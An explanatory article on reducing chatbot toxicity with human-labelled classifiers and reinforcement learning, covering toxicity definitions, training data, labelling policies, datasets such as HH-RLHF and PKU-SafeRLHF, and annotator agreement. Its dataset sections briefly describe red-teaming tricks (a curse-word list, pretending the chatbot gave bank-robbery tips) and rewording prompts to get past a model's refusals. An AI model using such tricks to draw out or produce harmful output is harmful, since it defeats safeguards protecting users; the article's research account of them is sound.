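# Reducing toxicity in chatbots with human-labelled classifiers and reinforcement learning

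## What toxicity is and how training reduces it

A language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, assigning probabilities to the possible continuations and drawing from them. It learns those probabilities from very large collections of text, much of it from the web, where some of the text is toxic, meaning that it contains insults, slurs, threats or sexual abuse. A base model, which has learned only to continue text, will sometimes produce toxic text too, and developers who turn a base model into a chatbot try to train it not to. In one common method, people judge examples of text, and a second model learns to reproduce their judgments as a score. In the last stage, which is a form of reinforcement learning, the chatbot writes replies, the second model scores them, and the chatbot is adjusted to write more of the kinds of reply that score well.

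### Toxicity and harm

Much of the research borrows its definition of toxicity from online comment moderation. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, built Perspective API, a free service that scores comments for moderators. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and would probably make someone leave the conversation. The service also gives separate scores for insults, profanity, threats, identity attacks and sexually explicit text. It closes after 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, but years of published results depend on its scores.

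The definition describes an effect on readers, so a list of forbidden words can't determine what counts as toxic. A chatbot that calls a user's question stupid is toxic by this definition, even if it uses no slurs or threats. At DeepMind, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) adopted the definition in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* and warned that judgments of toxicity vary with the rater's cultural background and the context the rater imagines. Their raters encountered ambiguity in sarcasm, news-style accounts of violence, and toxic text quoted by a writer who disagrees with it.

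Current safety work mostly aims to reduce harm, which is a broader category than toxicity. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes an industry benchmark that tests chatbots in 12 hazard categories. One is hate, and others are violent crimes, indiscriminate weapons, self-harm, privacy and unsafe specialist advice. A chatbot can fail in any of these others while remaining polite. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from the developers of the Qwen language models, puts insults, threats and hate speech under "unethical acts", along with misinformation about ethics.

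Toxic language is different from harmful help, though a reply can contain both. A chatbot that answers a spelling question and calls the user an idiot is being toxic without giving dangerous help. A polite plan for robbing a bank is harmful but contains no toxic language. A letter full of slurs and threats, written for a user to post through a neighbour's door, is both toxic and harmful. The distinction matters when reading results, because a chatbot can improve its harm score by refusing questions about weapons while remaining just as rude.

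### Why a base model turns toxic

In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) looked for the source of toxicity in the training text. They ran Perspective on the web pages OpenAI's GPT-2 was trained on, and it rated 4.3% of the documents as more likely toxic than not. The share was 2.1% in an open replica of that collection.

They then split 100,000 sentences of web text in half and had several base models complete each first half 25 times, using up to 20 tokens each time. When the first half was not toxic, GPT-2 produced at least one toxic continuation for 48% of prompts, GPT-3 for 50%, and CTRL, when set to write in the style of Wikipedia, for 44%. When the first half was toxic, GPT-2's figure rose to 88%. These percentages count the worst of 25 attempts, so the typical output was less toxic than they suggest. If every prompt carried the same risk, a rate of just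 under 3% per continuation would be enough to give 50%. Even that rate would mean many toxic replies from a service that answers millions of people.

Some innocent openings led every model tested to produce toxic text. Many of these ended with an opening quotation mark or the start of a stock phrase, such as "full of", that an insult would naturally complete. A base model produces a plausible continuation of the text rather than a reply to a person, and on the web that continuation is sometimes abuse.

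Experiments that change the training data support this account. When Gehman and colleagues trained GPT-2 further on non-toxic web pages, its 48% figure fell to 23%; further training on toxic pages raised it to 77%. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained one-billion-parameter models from scratch on clean web text mixed with varying amounts of text from the forum 4chan. When 10% of the mixture came from 4chan, the toxicity score of the base model's continuations rose from 31 to 46 out of 100. These models are small or old by present standards, but large language models can still write toxic text after benign inputs, as *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (2026) notes.

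### Labels and comparisons

Labelling is one of two ways human judgment enters the training. A person reads a single text and records whether it is toxic. In *Ex Machina*, Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) collected labels from crowdworkers on more than 100,000 Wikipedia comments and trained a classifier to detect personal attacks. The classifier performed as well as the pooled judgment of three crowdworkers, and they used it to score 63 million further comments. The practical reason for training a classifier is that no team of people could read that many. Labelling still takes a lot of unpleasant work, and OpenAI contracted some of its own out to workers in Kenya.

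In a preference comparison, a person sees two replies to the same prompt and picks one. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) had crowdworkers try to provoke Anthropic's chatbot into bad behaviour, a practice called red-teaming. At each turn the workers saw two replies and chose the more harmful one. The researchers then trained a reward model on these choices to score individual replies.

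Labels and comparisons keep different information. If one reply sneers at the user and another threatens violence, a label marks both as toxic and loses the difference between them. A comparison records that the threat is worse, but not whether the sneer is acceptable, and it would look the same if both replies had been mild. The score also reflects what the judges count as harmful. Bai and colleagues largely left the meaning of "harmful" to their crowdworkers, who could succeed by getting the model either to use toxic language or to help with something like a bank robbery, so their reward model measures harm in a broad sense that includes more than toxic language.

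### Three uses of a classifier

A safety classifier estimates the probability that a text is harmful, or that it is toxic if the classifier's labels concern only language. Developers can use this estimate before training the chatbot, during training, or after the chatbot has written a reply.

Before training, developers can run the classifier over the web text and remove whatever it rates as toxic. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, surveyed 55 technical reports and found toxicity classifiers in the data preparation for Qwen, Gemma, OLMo and other models. Lucy Vasserman, who led engineering on Perspective, told Tech Brew (*How Google's forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer*, 2023) that over-filtering can leave a model unable to talk about some identities, because words like "gay" and "Muslim" so often appear next to harassment. Stranisci and Hardmeier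 measured an effect of this kind in one common classifier, which removed 0.9% of the sentences that named Western women and 0.3% of those that named Western men. Perspective removed the two at almost the same rate.

Filtering toxic text out of the training data may also make toxicity harder to reduce later. Li and colleagues trained their models with DPO, which learns directly from preference comparisons. The model with 10% of its text from 4chan ended at a toxicity score of 13, while the model with clean data ended at 30, although it had started lower. They suggest that a model that sees few toxic examples represents toxicity in a way that overlaps with unrelated concepts, so training cannot suppress it without affecting them too. The result comes from one small model family, and they say the right proportion for other models has to be found by experiment.

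After the chatbot has written a reply, a classifier can check it and block it if the probability that it is toxic passes a threshold. One version of Qwen3Guard scores the reply token by token, so that the system can stop it midway. Blocking needs no change to the chatbot, but anyone who runs the chatbot without the filter still gets the toxic replies. Checking also adds computation to every reply, which developers have worked to reduce. *GLiGuard* (2026) presents a classifier with 0.3 billion parameters as an alternative to models of 7 to 27 billion. Crude filters do little to reduce toxicity. When Gehman and colleagues barred GPT-2 from using a list of swearwords and slurs, its toxicity rate after innocent prompts fell from 48% to 43%.

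Finally, a developer can use the score as a reward in training, which changes the chatbot itself. The developer can combine this with filtering and blocking.

### Learning from a score

Ordinary training shows a language model a text and makes that text more probable. Reinforcement learning has no model answer to show. It repeats a cycle instead:

1. The chatbot receives a prompt.
2. It draws a response from its probabilities.
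3. A scorer returns a number for the response.
4. An update adjusts the chatbot's internal weights, so that responses with high scores become more probable and responses with low scores less so.

The chatbot under training is called the policy, and one can write it as π(y | x), the probability of response y given prompt x. If r(x, y) is the score, the aim is to raise the average score

J = Σ π(y | x) · r(x, y),

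where the sum runs over all possible responses. Suppose a chatbot answers some question politely nine times in ten, for a score of 0.98, and rudely one time in ten, for a score of 0.06. Its average is 0.89. If the rude answer becomes ten times rarer, the average rises to 0.97. Real chatbots have far too many possible responses for anyone to list, so the training program estimates the average from samples.

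Suppose a user asks how to get red wine out of a shirt, and the chatbot replies that any idiot knows to use salt. A classifier trained on human labels, including thousands of insulting comments marked as toxic, gives the reply a 94% probability of being toxic. The training program converts this to a reward of 0.06. Polite replies to the same question earned about 0.98, so the rude reply is far below average, and the update lowers the probability of every token in it. This includes "salt" as well as "idiot", because the reward is a single number for the whole reply. But the polite replies also mention salt, so their updates raise its probability again. One update makes the insult slightly less likely without adding a rule against it, and over many thousands of prompts, insults keep losing probability. A deduction called the KL penalty grows as the chatbot drifts from the model it started as,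 which discourages changes that raise the score but damage the chatbot's language.

The method clearly reduces toxic language on automatic measures. *Learning Tractable Distributions Of Language Model Continuations* (2025) lists results for a larger version of GPT-2, whose probability of toxic output fell from 25.4% to 4.4% after training with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. The output also became somewhat less varied. In the same comparison, a method called TRACE, which steers word choice as the model writes instead of using reinforcement learning, reached 1.6% and lost less variety.

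Harmlessness can conflict with helpfulness. A chatbot that declines every request does no harm, so a reward for harmlessness alone favours over-refusal, the rejection of requests that only look dangerous. Rewarding only helpfulness instead favours compliance with harmful requests, such as a request for help planning a bank robbery.

### From comment moderation to guard models

Toxicity classifiers were first developed to assess comments written by people. The Wikipedia study by Wulczyn and colleagues dates from 2016, and Perspective followed in 2017. Moderators at the *New York Times* and Reddit used Perspective to flag comments for review, Tech Brew reports. In 2020, Gehman and colleagues applied Perspective to the output of language models.

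The same year, Peng, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Reducing Non-Normative Text Generation from Language Models*, used a classifier to train GPT-2. The model completed a sentence, the classifier marked the result as acceptable or not, and a bad mark added a penalty to the quantity that training minimises. To make the effect visible, they first trained one copy of GPT-2 only on toxic comments. In that copy, the share of sentences that people judged toxic fell from 57% to 31%. In a copy first trained on a balanced mixture, it fell only from 33% to 29% on a test of 200 sentences, which is weak evidence of any change.

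In 2022, Bai and colleagues applied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to assistants of up to 52 billion parameters. They used comparisons between responses instead of labels, and rewarded both helpfulness and harmlessness.

The newest scorers are guard models, which are safety classifiers that developers build from a language model and supply with a written list of harm categories. Qwen3Guard, from October 2025, covers 119 languages and sorts text into safe, controversial and unsafe. Its developers use it both to stop replies and as a training reward. People wrote only some of its labels; the rest came from a vote among other Qwen models, with a small set of human annotations as the reference. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) relies on synthetic examples and pairs harmful prompts with harmless ones similar in topic or wording, so that the classifier learns to tell them apart. Both guards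 cover harm in the wide sense, but researchers still run the narrower experiment. *Dr. Post-Training* (2026), for example, trains a model with PPO on the prompts from 2020, takes its reward from a hate-speech detector, and measures the result with a second classifier not used in training.

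## Deciding what to label and collecting the text

Before training a toxicity classifier, developers have to decide what the labellers should mark and which texts they should read. Both decisions affect the reward later used to train the chatbot. If the labelling guidelines leave out some kind of abuse, or the chosen texts contain none of it, the chatbot may never lose reward for producing it.

### From a written policy to a labelling task

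"Mark toxic language" is too vague an instruction for labellers to apply consistently. Developers divide it into categories, grade the categories by severity and write rules for borderline cases. Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, describe how OpenAI did this for its moderation classifier. The classifier covers harm in a wide sense, with categories for sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment. Hate has four codes:

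- H2: hateful text that threatens a group or calls for violence against it
- H1: derogatory stereotypes, and support for hateful statements
- H0.a: neutral statements that refer to a group's identity
- H0.b: hateful speech that the writer quotes in order to comment on it

OpenAI treats only H2 and H1 as undesired. Labellers use the H0 codes for text that resembles hate but isn't. The severity levels separate a call to kill all members of a group from a claim that they are dishonest. Markov and colleagues say that subcategories like these can also greatly reduce disagreement between labellers.

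Severity can also refer to consequences. Ji, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *PKU-SafeRLHF*, present a Peking University dataset with 19 harm categories and three severity levels. Minor harm needs no outside help, moderate harm needs the authorities or professionals, and severe harm affects whole groups and needs a national or international response. Among insults, swearing at someone is minor, an influential person's insult to a group is moderate, and an organised defamation campaign that ends in violence is severe. Almost anything a rude chatbot could write to its user would count as minor on this scale, so a developer concerned with toxic language would need to divide the minor level further.

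Written rules still leave gaps, which labellers fill with their own judgment. OpenAI held regular sessions to go over ambiguous texts and disagreements between labellers and auditors, then added definitions and examples to the instructions. Random checks could have hidden poor labelling, because about 97% of randomly sampled texts were safe and a labeller who marked everything safe would have agreed with an auditor that often. For each category, the auditors therefore checked ten texts that labellers had marked as undesired, which exposed false alarms, and ten that the current classifier rated more than 50% likely to be undesired, which exposed cases the labellers had missed.

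### Four hard cases

Two careful developers can still write policies that conflict. Suppose one adopts a wording policy, under which a text is toxic if it contains a slur, threat or insult, whoever is speaking. The other adopts a stance policy, under which a text is toxic if its writer attacks or demeans people, in whatever words. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026) draws a similar line between surface wording and harmful orientation, and adds actionable detail as a third criterion for wider harm. The two policies disagree on all four of these texts:

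| Text | Wording policy | Stance policy |
|---|---|---|
| A user repeats the slur a councillor used and says he should resign | Toxic | Not toxic |
| A gay man writes that "we queers" look after each other | Toxic | Not toxic |
| The villain of a short story tells the hero "I will kill you" | Toxic | Not toxic |
| A courteous letter argues that people of one religion are unfit to teach | Not toxic | Toxic |

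OpenAI's code H0.b follows the stance policy on quoted slurs. There are still arguments for the wording policy. A homework helper for children may have no need to print slurs at all, and abusive users can put quotation marks around anything.

Whether a reclaimed slur should be labelled toxic depends on who is speaking, which a labeller often can't tell from one line of text. A chatbot doesn't belong to any group that could reclaim a slur, so a developer might reasonably accept "we queers" from a user but reject it when the chatbot uses it unprompted.

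Markov and colleagues concede that their labels may not suit every use. They label "I will kill you" as violence, but note that it may be acceptable in a story. A developer of a writing tool would want an exception for fiction, and would then have to decide how to handle a request for three pages of a character abusing Muslims.

The polite letter contains no word that a filter would catch, but under OpenAI's policy it is a derogatory stereotype (H1). A chatbot trained only on labels from the wording policy could learn to express the same contempt politely.

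Real policies differ in this way. Ji and colleagues' guidelines for annotators give an example in which a user asks for profane words and the reply lists them. The guidelines class the reply as unsafe. The list doesn't attack anyone, so it would be hard to place under OpenAI's definitions of hate or harassment.

### Prompts, replies and pairs

A labeller can judge a prompt alone, judge a reply in the context of its prompt, or compare two replies. Labels on prompts help a service decide which requests to block. They can't supply the reward for training a chatbot, because the chatbot doesn't write the prompt and may answer an abusive one calmly.

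Annotators need to see the prompt to label a reply. "Yes, all of them" is harmless after a question about which windows to close and hateful after a question about whether immigrants are criminals. Ji and colleagues have annotators judge the question and answer together, and count a safe answer to a dangerous question as safe. Without that rule, a classifier could penalise a polite refusal because the request contained slurs.

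A labeller who compares two replies records which is better, but not whether the better one is acceptable. This causes much of the trouble in Anthropic's dataset, described below.

### Where the text comes from

Public comments are the easiest source of toxic text. Markov and colleagues cite a review of more than 60 datasets of abusive language, most of which drew on Twitter. But people write differently to a chatbot than to each other. Models trained on existing toxicity datasets did badly when *ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested them on real queries to an open-source chatbot.

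OpenAI had the same problem and measured how much each source of text helped. Its researchers tested hate classifiers on the company's traffic, using a scale where 1 means finding every hateful text with no false alarms. A classifier trained on about 90,000 public texts scored 0.42. Adding 69,000 synthetic examples raised this to 0.55, and adding 60,000 labelled texts from the service raised it to 0.84.

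Real chats are valuable, but few are toxic, and they contain personal information, which OpenAI masked before using them. Red-teaming produces far more harmful text per hour of work. But people who set out to trick a chatbot don't write like users who are merely angry, and they try only the attacks they can think of.

Developers can also have a language model write the examples. Public data on self-harm was scarce, so OpenAI gave GPT-3 templates that specified the narrator, the kind of text and a word to include. *ExpGuard* (2026) describes a dataset for specialist fields. The dataset's developers had GPT-4o write harmful prompts around technical terms, after adjusting their instructions to get past the model's refusals.

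Machine-written text saves labelling work only if nobody checks it. Markov and colleagues generated twice as many examples as they had labelled by hand and assumed that each one matched what they had asked for. Adding these examples made the classifier worse. Adding smaller batches of generated text that people had labelled improved it on rare categories.

### Finding rare examples

Random sampling wastes most of a labeller's time. Of the prompts OpenAI sampled, 0.017% contained hateful threats. At that rate, labellers would have to read nearly 600,000 prompts to find 100 examples.

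Active learning uses the current classifier to choose what people label next. OpenAI's version works in rounds:

1. The team draws a large random sample from the service's traffic.
2. The current classifier scores every text in it.
3. The team picks a small subset for labelling. Some texts come at random, some from those with high scores, and some from those with scores nearest 0.5, where the classifier is least sure.
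4. People label the subset, and the team trains a new classifier with the added labels.

Labels on uncertain texts improve the classifier the most, because they provide answers where its predictions are unreliable. High-scoring texts supply more examples of rare abuse and expose false alarms. The random share can catch new insults that the classifier confidently rates as safe, which the other two methods won't select.

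Markov and colleagues tested this against purely random selection. Both versions started with 6,000 labelled public texts and ran for three rounds. In each round the classifier scored 500,000 texts and people labelled about 2,000 of them.

| Share of selected texts labelled as | Random sampling | Active learning |
|---|---|---|
| Hate | 0.17% | 3.09% |
| Hate with threats or calls for violence | 0.03% | 0.67% |
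| Harassment | 0.55% | 6.41% |
| Safe | 96.57% | 59.54% |

At these rates, labelling 6,000 texts would find about two with hateful threats under random sampling and about 40 under active learning. After three rounds, the classifier trained with active learning was also better in every category. But the selected texts don't resemble ordinary traffic, so a developer still needs a random sample to measure how common abuse is.

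### The main datasets

Researchers outside the large companies mostly depend on public datasets, and these six are among the best known. Their sizes are in different units, so a larger number does not mean more information about toxicity.

| Dataset | Size | Source of text | Unit labelled | Labellers | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments (2019) | About 2 million comments | Public comments on news sites | Single comment | Crowdworkers | Toxic language |
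| ToxicChat (2023) | About 10,000 prompts | Real chats with an open chatbot | Prompt | Researchers, after automatic screening | Mainly toxicity |
| HH-RLHF (2022) | About 169,000 pairs | Crowdworkers' chats with Anthropic's models, including red-teaming | Pair of replies | The same crowdworkers | Helpfulness and wider harm |
| PKU-SafeRLHF (2025) | 265,000 question-answer pairs; 166,800 comparisons | Mostly machine-written prompts, with replies from Llama-based models | Reply in context, and pair of replies | 28 annotators assisted by GPT-4 | Wider harm |
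| WildGuardMix (2024) | About 92,000 items | Mostly machine-written, with some real chats | Prompt, and reply in context | GPT-4, with human labels for the test set | Wider harm |
| Aegis 2.0 (2025) | About 34,000 items | Red-teaming and jailbreak prompts, with replies from Mistral-7B | Dialogue, and reply in context | People for dialogues, a jury of language models for replies | Wider harm |

Only Civil Comments is limited to toxic language, with separate labels for obscenity, threats, insults and sexually explicit text. A classifier trained on one of the wider datasets may do well overall because it recognises requests for drugs or fraud, but still be poor at recognising insults.

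The datasets also share material. Aegis 2.0 takes some of its material from HH-RLHF, as *Enforcing LLM Safety through DMD-based Classification of Prompt-Response Embedding Dynamics* (2026) notes, and ExpGuard takes material from both. The questions a small group of crowdworkers thought to ask in 2022 therefore still influence what newer classifiers learn to recognise.

Newer collections such as *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026) cover images as well as text. *SafeAtlas-VL* has 15 harm categories and uses a five-level scale instead of labelling content safe or unsafe. The categories come from earlier benchmarks and the usage policies of OpenAI, Meta, Google and Anthropic.

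### How Anthropic collected HH-RLHF

HH-RLHF is the dataset of comparisons that Anthropic collected for its 2022 work on RLHF. The "HH" stands for "helpful and harmless". Bai and colleagues recruited US-based workers through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and the freelance site Upwork. Early on, about 20 people produced about 80% of the data. The researchers kept a group of around 30 regulars, chosen mainly for how well they wrote and how varied their conversations were. They didn't screen workers on which replies they preferred, and the workers' preferences matched the researchers' only about 63% of the time. A second, larger group worked less regularly and mostly did red-teaming.

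Workers on the helpfulness task asked the chatbot for advice or help with writing, and at each turn chose the more helpful and honest of two replies. Red-teamers saw a page headed "Make an AI Assistant Say Bad Things", with instructions to get obnoxious, offensive and harmful statements out of the chatbot but no definition of harm. Later messages to the regular workers suggested tricks, such as giving the chatbot a list of curse words and asking what came next, or thanking it for yesterday's tips on robbing a bank. The messages also suggested treating factual errors on important questions as harmful, so some of the red-teaming data may concern factual errors rather than toxic language or dangerous help.

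Each conversation continued from the reply the red-teamer had picked as more harmful. A typical conversation yielded about four comparisons and got worse as it went on. The researchers wanted workers to be able to fully trick the models, which suited other research they were doing. They later advised others to have users choose the better reply instead, because their design had made it harder to train a chatbot that was both helpful and harmless.

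Workers also rated how strongly they preferred one reply over the other. The researchers discarded comparisons with the weakest rating and weighted the rest equally, so a choice between a threat and a mild joke counted the same as a choice between two rude replies.

They gathered the data in three batches:

| Batch | Model that wrote the replies | Helpfulness comparisons | Red-teaming comparisons |
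|---|---|---|---|
| Base | A 52-billion-parameter model trained to imitate a well-behaved assistant, before any RLHF | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Rejection sampling | The same kind of model, usually drafting 16 replies for an early reward model to choose from | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Online | A series of RLHF models, updated about weekly for five weeks | 22,000 | None |

The harmlessness data makes up only about a quarter of the dataset, and nearly all of it comes from the earliest and weakest model. Red-teamers picked the more harmful of two replies, so in the published version the other reply is labelled "chosen".

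### What audits of the harmlessness data found

Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, read a random tenth of these chosen replies, about 4,200 conversations, and sorted them into three groups:

- Acceptable, 11.8%: the chatbot declined for reasons of safety or explained why the request was harmful.
- Unhelpful, 44.5%: the chatbot failed to understand, repeated the question or produced nonsense.
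- Harmful, 43.7%: the chatbot answered the harmful request or expressed harmful opinions, and the other reply was worse.

The unhelpful group is probably large partly because the model that wrote the replies was weak. Chehbouni and colleagues did the labelling themselves, with one reader per conversation, so the exact percentages are uncertain. A separate effort to clean the data supports the general picture. *Elephant in the Room* (2024) reports that, of 2,307 pairs from the base red-teaming set, the cleaning removed 903 (39%) because even the chosen reply was toxic or otherwise harmful. In one, the chatbot tells the user, "I think you need to get a new mom." The cleaning removed another 116 because the two replies were about equally good. Of the 1,284 pairs that remained, 485 had the worse reply marked as the preferred one.

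These faults affect training in different ways. A reward model can learn something from a pair of bad replies, because one may be less bad than the other, but a chatbot trained to imitate the chosen reply can learn to give bad replies itself. Reversed preferences mislead both kinds of training because they mark the worse reply as better. Unhelpful replies can teach a chatbot to respond to difficult questions by failing to understand them.

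Chehbouni and colleagues also found that red-teamers had very different ideas of harm. Some asked about violent crime and bestiality, while others asked what the chatbot would write in alphabet soup or whether time flows only forwards. The dataset has no severity labels to tell these questions apart. Words such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" appeared more often in the harmlessness data than in the helpfulness data, so a model could learn to associate the words themselves with danger.

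Estimates of how many labels are wrong across both halves of HH-RLHF vary widely. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) uses a statistical method to estimate the share at 39%. In *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026), Song, Watson and colleagues at Google looked for labels that clashed with those on similar conversations. They flagged 8,500 of the 160,800 training pairs and had Gemini 3.1 Pro compare each with the similar pair that contradicted it most. Gemini found 3,873 flawed records, including some with a harmful instruction ranked above a safe refusal. It also found fault with about 15% of pairs picked at random.

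However, language models are not fully reliable at identifying such errors. Song and colleagues used Gemini to confirm 191 mistakes in the test data, but only 38 remained when they also required agreement from two other companies' models. The audits give good reason to distrust individual labels in HH-RLHF, but they don't establish a single error rate.

### PKU-SafeRLHF and the safer of two replies

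PKU-SafeRLHF avoids one weakness of HH-RLHF by recording more about each pair of replies. Annotators mark each reply as safe or unsafe, then say separately which is more helpful and which is safer. They can therefore record that both replies are unsafe but one is worse.

Language models wrote about 78% of the prompts. For each harm category, Ji and colleagues wrote guidelines and selected 30 example prompts, then had a model write new prompts at each of the three severity levels. A model also invented background in the user's voice, turning a bare question about poisoning a boss into a complaint about an employer who cuts wages. Three Llama-based models wrote the replies, and the researchers paired replies that differed in content.

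The labels are only partly human. Earlier labelling by people alone had been inconsistent, so annotators saw GPT-4's label and reasoning before giving their own. GPT-4 also did the first quality check, and a batch went to human inspectors only if at least 80% of a sample passed. This process probably makes the labels more consistent, but some of that consistency may come from annotators deferring to GPT-4.

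The extra labels help only if developers use them. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) wanted pairs with one safe and one unsafe reply, so they had GPT-4o-mini check 43,452 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF. It rated 82% of the "chosen" replies as unsafe. The dataset's own labels mark about half of all replies as unsafe, and the share should be lower among the safer replies in each pair. A stricter policy or a different selection of pairs may explain the gap.

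Kumar and colleagues found the opposite problem in HH-RLHF's single-turn conversations, where GPT-4o-mini rated 87% of the rejected replies as safe. Many of those pairs come from the helpfulness data, in which the rejected reply was just less useful. A toxicity classifier trained with "chosen" as clean and "rejected" as toxic would learn the wrong distinction from either dataset.

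## The people who label, how often they agree and what the work does to them

Two people following the same guidelines will sometimes label the same comment differently. A classifier learns from their labels, so developers need to know how often labellers agree and what to do when they don't.

### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of texts to which two labellers give the same label, but as with OpenAI's random checks, it can be high just because most of the text is harmless. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the labellers' agreement with the agreement expected by chance.

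Suppose Amina and Ben label the same 100 comments:

| | Ben: toxic | Ben: not toxic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amina: toxic | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Amina: not toxic | 10 | 70 | 80 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

They agree on 80 comments. Each marked 20% as toxic, so if they had done it at random, both would have chosen "toxic" for 4% of comments (0.2 × 0.2) and "not toxic" for 64% (0.8 × 0.8). Chance would therefore give 68% agreement. Kappa is the share of the remaining gap that they closed:

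κ = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.38

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For Amina and Ben, 0.38 is a fairer description than 80%. They both marked only ten comments as toxic, out of the 30 that at least one of them marked as toxic.

Kappa compares two labellers. For larger groups, researchers often use Krippendorff's alpha, which is also 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, but works with any number of labellers, missing ratings and graded scales. Alpha tends to be low for toxicity. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) gives an alpha of 0.27 for one large dataset of toxicity ratings, compared with 0.44 for politeness ratings.

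Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers agreed on 63% of about 320 comparisons from HH-RLHF, with a margin of error of about five percentage points. Two people choosing between replies by tossing coins would agree half the time, so 63% corresponds to a kappa of about 0.26. The comparisons covered both helpfulness and harmlessness, so the figure doesn't show how well people agree on toxic language alone. Bai and colleagues suspected that the sample was unrepresentative, because their reward model did worse on it than on the rest of the test data. The largest reward model still agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, perhaps because a model trained on many people's choices averages out some of their individual mistakes.

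### How background and beliefs affect ratings

Raters can disagree because some work carelessly or because careful people judge the same text differently. To tell these causes apart, researchers need many ratings of each text and some information about the raters.

Most datasets have three to five ratings per text. For the more detailed part of *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), 123 people in the United States, recruited for a balance of age and ethnic groups, each rated the same 350 conversations. In each conversation, someone had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. Raters answered 16 questions about the chatbot's last reply, covering harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation and politics, so DICES measures harm in the wide sense. If a rater answered "yes" to any question, that rater was counted as judging the reply unsafe.

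The researchers removed 19 raters for poor work such as rushing or giving every conversation the same label. The remaining 104 still disagreed often. A safety expert at the company had also labelled each conversation, and five more experts had checked the label. The expert label differed from the crowd's majority vote on 34% of conversations, including 30% of all conversations where the expert chose "unsafe" and the crowd chose "safe". The experts write the company's rating guidelines, so the gap may partly reflect their knowledge of the policy. A developer who relied on the crowd's majority would have missed many replies that the policy was meant to catch.

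Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, looked at toxic language specifically and asked raters about their beliefs. In their first study, 641 Americans rated 15 social media posts for offensiveness and racism. Five of the posts expressed prejudice against Black people, five used African American English and five contained swearing. The raters then answered questions about their politics and attitudes. For the five prejudiced posts, their answers correlated with their ratings as follows:

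| Rater's attitude | Correlation with offensiveness rating | Correlation with racism rating |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with statements on a scale of racist beliefs | −0.51 | −0.57 |
| Believes offensive speech should be free of restriction | −0.39 | −0.47 |
| Politically conservative | −0.37 | −0.44 |
| Believes hate speech harms its targets | 0.45 | 0.53 |

Scores on the racist-beliefs scale had a correlation of −0.51 with how offensive people found these posts, so they account for about a quarter of the variation in the ratings. Race made a smaller difference. Black raters gave an average of 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness, and white raters gave 3.59.

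The first study used only fifteen posts, so Sap and colleagues ran a second that was closer to ordinary labelling. 173 people rated 571 posts, with six ratings per post. Raters with higher scores for racist beliefs again found the anti-Black posts less offensive, and Perspective's scores for those posts were closer to these raters' scores than to other raters'. Conservative raters gave higher toxicity ratings to posts in African American English, and training on such ratings can bias a classifier against the dialect.

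Members of a targeted group also rate differently from outsiders, though not always more strictly. For *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) had 828 Americans judge whether 6,822 posts would be toxic to the group they mentioned. The posts were about eight groups, including Muslims, women and Asian people, and most had machine-written context around them. Three members of the group and three outsiders rated each post, and the two sides disagreed on 27.5% of posts. Outsiders more often saw toxicity where members didn't, especially in posts about women, Jewish people and LGBTQ+ people. The reverse was true for posts about Asian people. With only three raters on each side, some disagreements would occur by chance, but the differences in ratings were statistically significant.

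In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, who each rated five chatbot replies to prompts related to gender. Men rated the replies 18% less toxic than women did, while age, politics and ethnicity had no significant effect on toxicity ratings. Agreement on toxicity, measured by alpha, was 0.38 among women and the same among men, so asking only women or only men would still not have produced a consensus.

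### What ten ratings tell a classifier

Suppose a woman posts a computer program online and someone comments, "Not bad for a girl. Did your boyfriend help?" Four women and six men rate the comment, and three of the women and one of the men mark it as toxic. A developer can use these ratings to train a classifier in at least three ways. The last column shows the reward a chatbot would get for writing the comment, assuming the classifier reproduces its label exactly and the reward is 1 minus the probability of toxicity.

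| Method | What the classifier receives | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Not toxic (0) | 1.00 |
| Soft label | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Separate estimates for groups | Women 0.75, men 0.17 | 0.25 using the women's estimate, 0.83 using the men's |

Majority vote is simple, and it stops one careless rater from deciding a label. But it gives this comment the same label as "Nice work", and the result depends on who rates it. If 40% of all possible raters find a comment toxic and the developer asks three of them, the majority will call it toxic about 35% of the time. Near-identical comments will then get opposite labels. Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, point out that such inconsistencies add noise to training, and that people with relevant experience are outvoted whenever they are a minority.

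A soft label records how the raters split, so the chatbot loses some reward for a disputed comment, but less than for a threat. But a soft label also counts mistakes as opinions. If the DICES researchers had kept the 19 raters they removed, those raters' random or identical answers would have counted as evidence about the conversations.

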